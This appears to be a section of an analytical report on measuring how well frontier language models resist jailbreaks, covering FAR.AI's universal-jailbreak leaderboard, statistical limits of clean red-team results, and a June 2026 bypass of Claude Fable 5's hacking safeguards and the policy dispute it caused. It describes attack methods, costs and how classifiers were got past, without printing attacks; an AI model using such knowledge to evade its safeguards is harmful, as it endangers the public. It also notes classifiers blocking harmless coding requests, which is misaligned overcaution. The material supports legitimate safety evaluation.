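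### 1,500 attacks and 360 requests

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built their attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 based on what tends to work, without tailoring them to any model.

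The attacks used harmful requests from a list of 360, with 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions with little legitimate use, and half state a harmful purpose openly. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a field (75%). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies contrasts universal jailbreaks with one-off lapses because a harmful project usually takes many exchanges with a model.

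Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken over two million attempts. The researchers therefore tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from that field if it failed on more than four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and any that succeeded on at least half of those were tried on all 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first screen, so the shortcut loses few such attacks.

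| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-chosen attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. But the expert-chosen attacks did best in the same fields as the random ones, so experience mostly helped the red-teamer find the same weaknesses faster.

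The comparison between the four models is fairly even-handed. They faced the same attacks and requests, and the same software scored their answers. But the researchers ran the first screen of Fable 5 and Sol at a lower reasoning effort than the other two. They say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have put Fable 5 and Sol, the models that resisted the attacks, at a disadvantage.

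The scoring software is a bigger concern. People checked 600 answers by hand and found that it had counted 2% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 24% of the real successes. At those rates, an attack that works on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and fall short of the 75% standard. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The software is unlikely to have missed many successes against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. People also checked 200 randomly chosen attempts on two of their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real successes.

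### Biology, where all four models held

No attack was universal in biology against any of the four models. For Grok and Gemini, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring software missed a third of the real successes in biology. An attack that worked on every biology request would have scored about 67% on average and would not have counted as universal. Attacks could still meet the standard, since ten of the expert-chosen ones did so in biology against the older Grok 4.3.

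Filters are a likely reason for the strong results in biology. When the researchers sent the requests without any jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked most biology requests before the model could answer: 82% for Grok, 90% for Sol, 99% for Gemini and 100% for Fable 5. Grok's and Gemini's systems blocked no explosives requests this way, and the attacks succeeded against both models. Sol's system blocked only 8% of them, but Sol still withstood the attacks, so it must have had other effective defences, such as trained refusals or filters on its answers.

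Fable 5 blocked every plain request in all five fields. Anthropic says it gave the model's filters a larger safety margin than before, and that they block more harmless requests as a result. FAR.AI's test did not measure how often the model blocks harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

FAR.AI argues that attackers who fail with one model will try another, so public safety depends on the available model with the weakest safeguards. This holds only if that model can do what the attacker needs. The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. They also counted all universal jailbreaks equally, however serious the help they unlock.

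### What the price of a jailbreak means

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000. FAR.AI calculated these two figures differently. The $58 is what it spent on random attacks against Grok, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found none for Fable 5 and Sol, so it calculated a lower bound instead.

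Suppose an attacker tries random combinations until one works. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal, 1,000 random draws would miss them all only 5% of the time. FAR.AI found none in 1,000, so it can be 95% confident that the share is below about 0.3%, which means the attacker should expect to try at least 333 combinations. FAR.AI calculates that confirming an attack is universal takes 103 requests. Testing 333 combinations on 103 requests each takes about 34,000 attempts, so a total of $14,200 works out to roughly 40 cents per attempt.

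To save money, an attacker would first try each combination on eight requests and drop the combinations that fail. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak in a given field with and without this screening step. The ranges below exclude biology.

| Model | Full test of every combination | Short screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $719 to $954 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,900 to $6,200 | $307 to $581 |
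| Fable 5 and Sol | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

The shortcut makes Grok and Gemini 5 to 11 times cheaper to break but leaves the bound for the other two unchanged. The bound therefore appears to include the cost of fully testing every combination, even those that a short screen would eliminate. In the first column, which is the fairer comparison, the two models that withstood the attacks cost at least 15 times as much to break as Grok and at least twice as much as Gemini. The true ratios could be far higher, because there may be no universal jailbreak to find, but the test doesn't establish a hundredfold gap. The order of the models is more certain, since it stayed the same under every assumption that Timm and colleagues varied.

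The estimates also leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's software, because they assume the attacker already has it. Even so, $14,200 is fairly low. The question in the example safety case described earlier was whether a novice with less than $30,000 would make the effort to get past the safeguards. FAR.AI's lower bound doesn't rule that out for any of the four models.

### Current models and expert hours

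Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming contests, measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards and obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these rates for three models from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
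| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 249 universal jailbreaks and none. The results are compatible because an attack can succeed occasionally without being universal. An attack that works on 3% of requests would almost never pass FAR.AI's first screen, but it could still be useful to someone who needs a single answer and can keep trying. At 1.4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

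Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded even once, so the average is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts broke the older model's biology safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

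The fortyfold increase comes from only two models in one of the best-defended fields. AISI found much less progress in other fields, at some other companies and in open-weight models. As in the hijacking contest CAISI described, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance in AISI's data. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them. FAR.AI's results fit this, since Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks among the random attacks than Grok 4.3, the model it replaced.

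By the time of that report, experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Because software can now do part of the search, hours of expert work are becoming a less reliable measure of how well a model is defended.

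### Why attack success rates from different tests don't compare

FAR.AI, Gray Swan and AISI all measure resistance to attack, but they count different things.

| Test | What it counts |
|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in a field |
| Gray Swan's benchmarks | The chance that one attempt succeeds |
| Gray Swan's contest | Successes per message sent |
| AISI | Expert time until a universal jailbreak |

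No formula converts one of these measures into another. In the contest, someone whose approach works every time, but only at the end of a 20-message conversation, has a success rate of 5%. The results also differ on which field is better defended. FAR.AI and AISI found the strongest safeguards in biology, while all three models in Gray Swan's table did worse in biology than in chemistry. The safeguards may have changed since July, or Gray Swan's biology attacks may be better than its chemistry attacks.

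In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. They liken breaking the first condition to running a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

In one of their examples, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival. For the first rate, a request counted as answered if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was based on a single response per request. A method that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392), so the difference in counting could explain most or all of the gap.

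Even when two tests count the same thing, errors in scoring can make equally safe systems look different. If a is the true success rate, the rate that a tester reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes caught) × a + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − a)

Suppose attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems. On the first, the scoring software catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the reported rate is 45% + 15% = 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 38% + 8% = 46%. The second system appears much safer, even though the software is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the software separately on each system. FAR.AI did this for earlier models and found similar miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (25%) and Grok 4.3 (23%).

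The choice of requests can also make a test misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests from a test by Chu and colleagues, who had reported success rates above 80% for such requests on two OpenAI models. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten. A high success rate isn't evidence of weak safeguards if the model is allowed to answer the requests. FAR.AI reduced this problem by having outside experts review its technical requests, though the experts agreed less about the requests on chemistry and explosives.

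### How much evidence a clean result carries

Some critics conclude from such problems that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disagrees and calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful answers. Under the riskier one, the rate is p_u. Under the safer one, it is p_s, which Kaur sets at half of p_u. As with repeated runs, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is

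[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly the result favours the safer hypothesis.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the riskier rate is 1%, a model with that rate has only a 0.5% chance of a clean result on a test of that size, while a model with half that rate has a 7.4% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.073, so after a clean result, someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should give the riskier one a probability of about 7%.

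If the riskier rate is 0.1%, the riskier model has a 59% chance of a clean result and the safer model has a 77% chance, a ratio of 0.77. A clean result then lowers the probability of the riskier hypothesis only from 50% to 44%. At 0.001%, a clean result barely changes that probability, because either kind of model would almost certainly pass.

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favour of one hypothesis. The table also shows the evidence from a test with exactly one failure in 520 prompts.

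| Riskier rate | Failures expected from the riskier model | Clean result | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 3.8 bits for safer | 2.8 bits for safer |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.9 bits for safer | 0.9 bits for safer |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.4 bits for safer | 0.6 bits for riskier |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.04 bits for safer | 0.96 bits for riskier |
| 0.001% | 0.005 | 0.004 bits for safer | 1.0 bit for riskier |

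A single failure can favour the safer hypothesis. In 520 prompts, the riskier model, with a failure rate of 1%, should fail about five times and the safer one two or three times. One failure is fewer than expected from either, but it fits the safer model better.

One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the riskier model's failure rate is below about 0.13%. At that rate, the riskier model would fail about 0.7 times per test on average, and either result shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.4, in opposite directions. At much lower rates, a clean result is likely from either model and so barely distinguishes them, while a failure is almost twice as likely to come from the riskier one. The threshold is lower for larger tests, at about 0.0007% for 100,000 prompts.

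A single successful attack gives at most one bit of evidence for the riskier hypothesis, because the riskier rate is only twice the safer one. It is much stronger evidence that the model can produce the harmful answer at all. A success that testers can reproduce almost settles that question, while 520 failed attacks leave it open. The success must be real, though. If scoring software wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks as successes, several hundred thousand attempts would produce thousands of false alarms even if no attack worked. FAR.AI avoids this problem by requiring 54 successes out of 72 before it counts a jailbreak.

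The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who begins with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs a clean result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts at a riskier rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%. A benchmark can therefore provide good evidence about fairly common harms, but it would need to be impractically large to do so for very rare catastrophic ones.

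### Zero successes in 1,500 attacks

Similar arithmetic applies to FAR.AI's trials, which are whole attacks rather than prompts like Kaur's. If 0.2% of all possible attacks were universal against Fable 5, the chance that none of 1,500 random attacks would be universal is 0.998^1,500, or 5%. Finding none would therefore put the share below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, provided the attacks were random and independent.

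Only the 1,000 attacks drawn by computer meet that description, so 0.3% is the better figure. FAR.AI's components can form more than 100 million combinations. Even 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, and an attacker needs only one. The bound limits how quickly someone could find a universal jailbreak by random search, so FAR.AI can convert it into a price, but it doesn't limit how much harm a person could do after finding one.

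The 500 expert-chosen attacks can't be counted as extra random draws in the calculation. One red-teamer chose them all from experience, and another expert might have chosen very different ones. A defence that stops one of them may also stop many others for the same reason. In one respect, each failure is stronger evidence than the failure of a random attack, because the red-teamer's choices worked 12 times as often as random attacks on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. But no one knows what share of all attacks they represent.

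Even the random attacks are independent only as a sample from FAR.AI's own collection. They come from 23 basic strategies, with about 43 attacks for each, and attacks that share a strategy partly repeat one another if we want to know whether a model would resist strategies outside that collection. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. FAR.AI doesn't report a correlation, but if it were 0.1, with 43 attacks per group, the 1,000 attacks would count as only about 190 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to 1.6%.

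Adaptive attacks break the assumption completely. An adaptive attacker studies each response and adjusts the next attempt, so the attempts depend on one another. By Kaur's count, an expert who makes 100 such attempts has run only one trial. A second trial would need to start from scratch with a different person, or at least without using anything learned from the first.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, including the automated attack AISI introduced in February, because they cost too much to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The clean results of Fable 5 and Sol therefore don't cover the kind of attack most likely to break them, and FAR.AI says these results are "not a certificate of safety".

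### Attacks that work on safe and unsafe models alike

A failed attack is evidence of safety only if it would have been more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than against a safe one. If a red-teaming campaign has probability q₁ of breaking an unsafe model and q₀ of breaking a safe one, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) after a failed campaign and q₁/q₀ after a successful one. These are Kaur's invented rates for a failed campaign, to which this report adds the case of equal rates and the results for a successful campaign, calculated the same way.

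| Breaks an unsafe model | Breaks a safe model | Evidence from a failure | Evidence from a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.2 bits for safe | 3.2 bits for unsafe |
| 90% | 85% | 0.6 bits for safe | 0.1 bits for unsafe |
| 90% | 90% | none | none |

All three campaigns break an unsafe model 90% of the time, so that success rate alone doesn't show which is the best test of safety. The campaign in the bottom row is useless for judging safety because it is just as likely to break a safe model. When the riskier rate is 0.1%, a single failure by the campaign in the top row provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark. Improving the attacks can therefore provide the same evidence with much less effort than adding prompts.

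Attacks that fail on every model also can't show which model is safer. FAR.AI sent its 180 openly harmful requests to each model ten times without a jailbreak, and none of the four ever complied. That result doesn't distinguish Grok from Fable 5, although they differed enormously once FAR.AI used jailbreaks. AISI's experts, by contrast, have broken every system they tested, so only the time they needed to break each one can show whether it is safer than the others.

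To estimate q₁, testers need what Kaur calls a positive control, a model already known to have the weakness they are looking for. Grok and Gemini serve this purpose in FAR.AI's test. If all four models had resisted the attacks, the reason might have been that the attacks were poor. Because the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks against Grok and Gemini, their failure against Fable 5 and Sol is strong evidence that those two don't share the weaknesses. It is much weaker evidence that Fable 5 and Sol lack a weakness that neither Grok nor Gemini has, or one that only an adaptive attacker could find.

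The chance of breaking a safe model, q₀, is harder to estimate because testers need a model they already know is safe. If AISI can find a universal jailbreak in every system, such a model may not exist. Testers can still use a less strict definition of "safe", such as a model that takes at least 100 hours of expert work to break, and check how often a shorter campaign succeeds against models that meet it.

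## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026: judging how serious a bypass is

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but the model had already gone offline in June 2026, three days after its release, because of a narrower bypass. Researchers at Amazon had got past some of its safeguards against hacking, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, while the government considered it a threat to national security. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right because there was no agreed way to measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker.

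### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Fable 5's safeguards include AI-based filters called classifiers. When they block a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

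Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card as reporting that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on only some kinds of request.

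Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got Fable 5 to give useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. Anthropic also said that talking the model out of a refusal leaves the separate classifiers in place. The published accounts of the government's decision do not include Pliny's claim.

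On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials what its researchers had found. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration that night or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

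That afternoon, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. It made no exception for Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first use of US export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

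On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier.

### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a member of a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it revealed the flaws in response to other requests. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing fixes for the flaws. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work.

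Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on this ability, according to people familiar with them.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in the report. All eight models it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass, which matters because an attacker can use a weaker model instead only if its safeguards allow the work.

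Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in red-teaming. Anthropic used a capability comparison to argue that the bypass did not matter much because its uplift was close to zero. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with what was already available. Red-teaming alone doesn't measure it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools.

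### What the comparison leaves open

For the outputs in Amazon's report, Anthropic's argument is good, because an attacker who can get the same list of flaws from GPT-5.5 gains little by tricking Fable 5 into producing it. The main gap in the evidence is that Anthropic says the other models could find the flaws but not how often they did. A model that found them more reliably would still save an attacker time and money.

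It is much harder to say what else the bypass might have unlocked. Tasks that every model can do, like saturated benchmarks, don't reveal differences in capability. These invented results show how a test with harder flaws could settle the question.

| System | Easy flaws found, out of 20 | Hard flaws found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Fable 5 with the bypass, if the bypass is minor | 20 | 2 |
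| Fable 5 with the bypass, if the bypass is serious | 20 | 14 |

Only the hard flaws show whether a bypass is minor or serious, because the easy ones don't show whether someone using it gets the abilities of Mythos 5 or something closer to those of Opus 4.8.

A bypass for easy flaws might also work for hard ones, because a request about a piece of code can look the same in both cases and a classifier can't predict which flaws the model will find. But Fable 5's classifiers also check answers, so they might let an easy flaw through and stop a hard one. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes tests only on the flaws in Amazon's report. The company could test the bypass on harder flaws itself, since it has all three models.

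Anthropic was also judging its own product, and finding the bypass serious would have kept that product off the market. Outside evidence supports parts of its account. Moussouris read the report and agreed with Anthropic, though Anthropic had chosen to show it to her. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) says that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, but Moussouris, who also signed, says that her colleagues had not read the report. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but very strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

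Under Anthropic's own rules, the exploit demonstration also looks more serious than the list of flaws. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classes finding flaws as low-risk if other models can already find them and high-risk if they can't. It also classes writing exploits as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Under these rules, Fable 5 should have refused the demonstration even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

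### The government's case

The government was worried about the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. Dawn reports that in the letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and kept it from wide release. It then released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with only the safeguards to limit those abilities.

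According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. He argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

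This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with weaker models. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards could expose what Mythos 5 can do, while the same gap in GPT-5.5's safeguards exposes at most what GPT-5.5 can do. An administration official drew a similar distinction, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. On this view, Amazon's outputs were only the minimum that the bypass could produce.

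The government may also have had evidence beyond Amazon's report. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency reviewed the problem and believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. If the agency was right, the gap in the safeguards was much wider than the one Anthropic described. But Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Semafor's report that a group linked to China had already gained access relies on unnamed sources, and Nolan notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

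Suspending a model can make sense even when the bypass is probably minor. Suppose that leaving a seriously compromised model online would do 100 times as much harm as suspending a safe one. Suspension is then the better choice if the chance of a serious bypass is above about 1% (1/101). If the ratio is only 5, the threshold rises to about 17% (1/6). The ratio depends partly on how much defenders lose during a suspension, so security experts and the administration could reach opposite conclusions from the same report. The calculation also has to be repeated as evidence arrives, because a suspension that is justified for a day while testers try the bypass on more difficult flaws may not be justified for two and a half weeks.

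The measure was poorly suited to the problem because it restricted people by nationality. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and the measure would have cut off allied governments' security staff along with Russian spies. Dawn also reports that export control experts doubted whether the rules covered remote access to a model.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before Congress. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied acting on a phone call and said the department had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also confirmed that no other agencies had carried out a review, and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

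### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic trained the additional classifier with the government to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Like CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 with published jailbreaks, this result covers a known attack, so it is weaker evidence of how well the new defence would block variations written to get round it.

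Requests that the new classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The classifier therefore does little to keep an attacker from getting the results Amazon got. But because Fable 5 no longer handles those requests, any harder flaws that only it could find should stay hidden. The classifier makes most sense as a precaution, since Anthropic's comparison left open whether Fable 5 can find such flaws.

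The classifier also flags more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests. Suppose that one coding request in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It would block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one. After the redeployment, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for hindering defenders, and argued that bugs do not disappear when a model's safeguards make them harder to find.

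### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute showed the need for a common standard and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Testers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. This table applies the axes to two invented jailbreaks.

| Axis | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
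|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Not at all: it finds flaws that free scanners also find | Very far: it speeds up experts who build exploits |
| Breadth: on how many targets and tasks does it work? | Almost any program | Many kinds of software |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort turns it into an attack? | Works on the first try | Needs a skilled user and dozens of tries |
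| Discoverability: how easily can attackers obtain it? | Anyone can find it online | Only one team knows it, and keeps it confidential |

Jailbreak A scores high on three axes but is rated CJS-0, because Anthropic stops the scoring if the capability gain is zero. Jailbreak B scores high on two axes and low on the other two, so it is rated well above A even though far fewer people could use it. If someone published Jailbreak B, its discoverability score would rise to the maximum and its severity could suddenly increase, even though the model hadn't changed.

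Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding scores is similar to multiplying dangers. If each point stood for a threefold increase, two points for gain and one for breadth would multiply the danger by 3² × 3 = 27. Zero points for gain would multiply it by 1, not 0. Without the rule about zero gain, a harmless jailbreak could therefore get a high total by being broad, easy and well known.

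The gain also depends on when the jailbreak happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The total sets a minimum severity level. Testers may not lower it, but they may raise it if the scores understate the risk, for example when a narrow and unreliable jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

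### Objections and later versions

Based on Anthropic's comparison, Amazon's bypass would be rated CJS-0, meaning that it provided no gain and would not be scored further. But it was still unclear whether the same technique worked on harder targets, which is partly a question of breadth. Ending the scoring at zero gain is safe only if testers have already tried tasks that weaker models can't do, because a bypass may show no gain on easy tasks but provide one on harder tasks.

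Measuring uplift against the best tools already available can also hide growth in the total danger, because the baseline rises with each release. Suppose six companies each release a model that lets attackers do 1.3 times as much as they could with the best existing tools. Each company can truthfully report a small uplift, but together the six releases multiply what attackers can do by 1.3⁶, or about 4.8. Comparing a jailbreak with current alternatives is a sensible way to decide how urgently to fix it, but tracking the total danger requires a fixed baseline.

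CNAS proposed a different set of axes four days before Anthropic published its own. The CNAS axes are universality, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many people can obtain the jailbreak, and "depth", meaning whether it works for a single answer, a conversation or a long agent task. Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that fails after one answer helps little with a multi-stage attack. Anthropic's scale measures depth only indirectly, through breadth and ease of use.

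CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the scoring. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants and test it on other companies' models. This would take the judgment away from the developer and show whether a bypass exposed more than its discoverers had tried to get. But the government was also a party to this dispute, so its scores would be easier to trust if it published the evidence behind them.

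Software security has long rated the severity of flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws lessons from that history. One is that severity and likelihood are different. CVSS rates how bad a flaw is, and specialists later built a separate system to estimate how likely attackers are to use it. Anthropic's scale combines the two, because it includes discoverability, which is mostly about likelihood.

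In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The idea has spread beyond one company, but the proposal is not yet a standard that developers and governments apply.

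The government's own standards are less visible. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request, reportedly over similar concerns about hacking. OpenAI also asked for a repeatable process. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outside researchers therefore can't check whether a bypass like Amazon's would be grounds for a suspension under the framework.

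### Measuring uplift with people

Anthropic compared models with models, but uplift is about what people can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes experiments with three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The researchers define the uplift ratio as

U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it)

The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's output. If people could not do the task at all without the AI, U is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that the model has created a new kind of attacker.

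The ratio depends heavily on what counts as an ordinary tool. In this invented example, novices look for 20 flaws in a harmless test program.

| Tools | Flaws found | Uplift from the jailbroken model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and scanners | 2 | 12/2 = 6 |
| The same, plus AI models already public | 10 | 12/10 = 1.2 |
| The same, plus the jailbroken model | 12 | |

The measured uplift would be sixfold if the baseline left out existing AI models, but only 20% if it included them. The lower figure is the relevant one for the Fable 5 dispute, because the other models remained available when Fable 5 was taken offline. The ratio also doesn't show the starting success rate. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, but the second produces ten times as many additional successes.

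The researchers recommend planning such experiments for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give U = 5 as an example. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 50% with it, about 28 people per group are enough. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 325 per group, and an experiment with only 28 per group would miss it about four times in five. A small trial can therefore detect a large uplift, but finding none doesn't show that a bypass is harmless. The researchers want claims of safety to rest on tests showing that the effect is below a limit set in advance.

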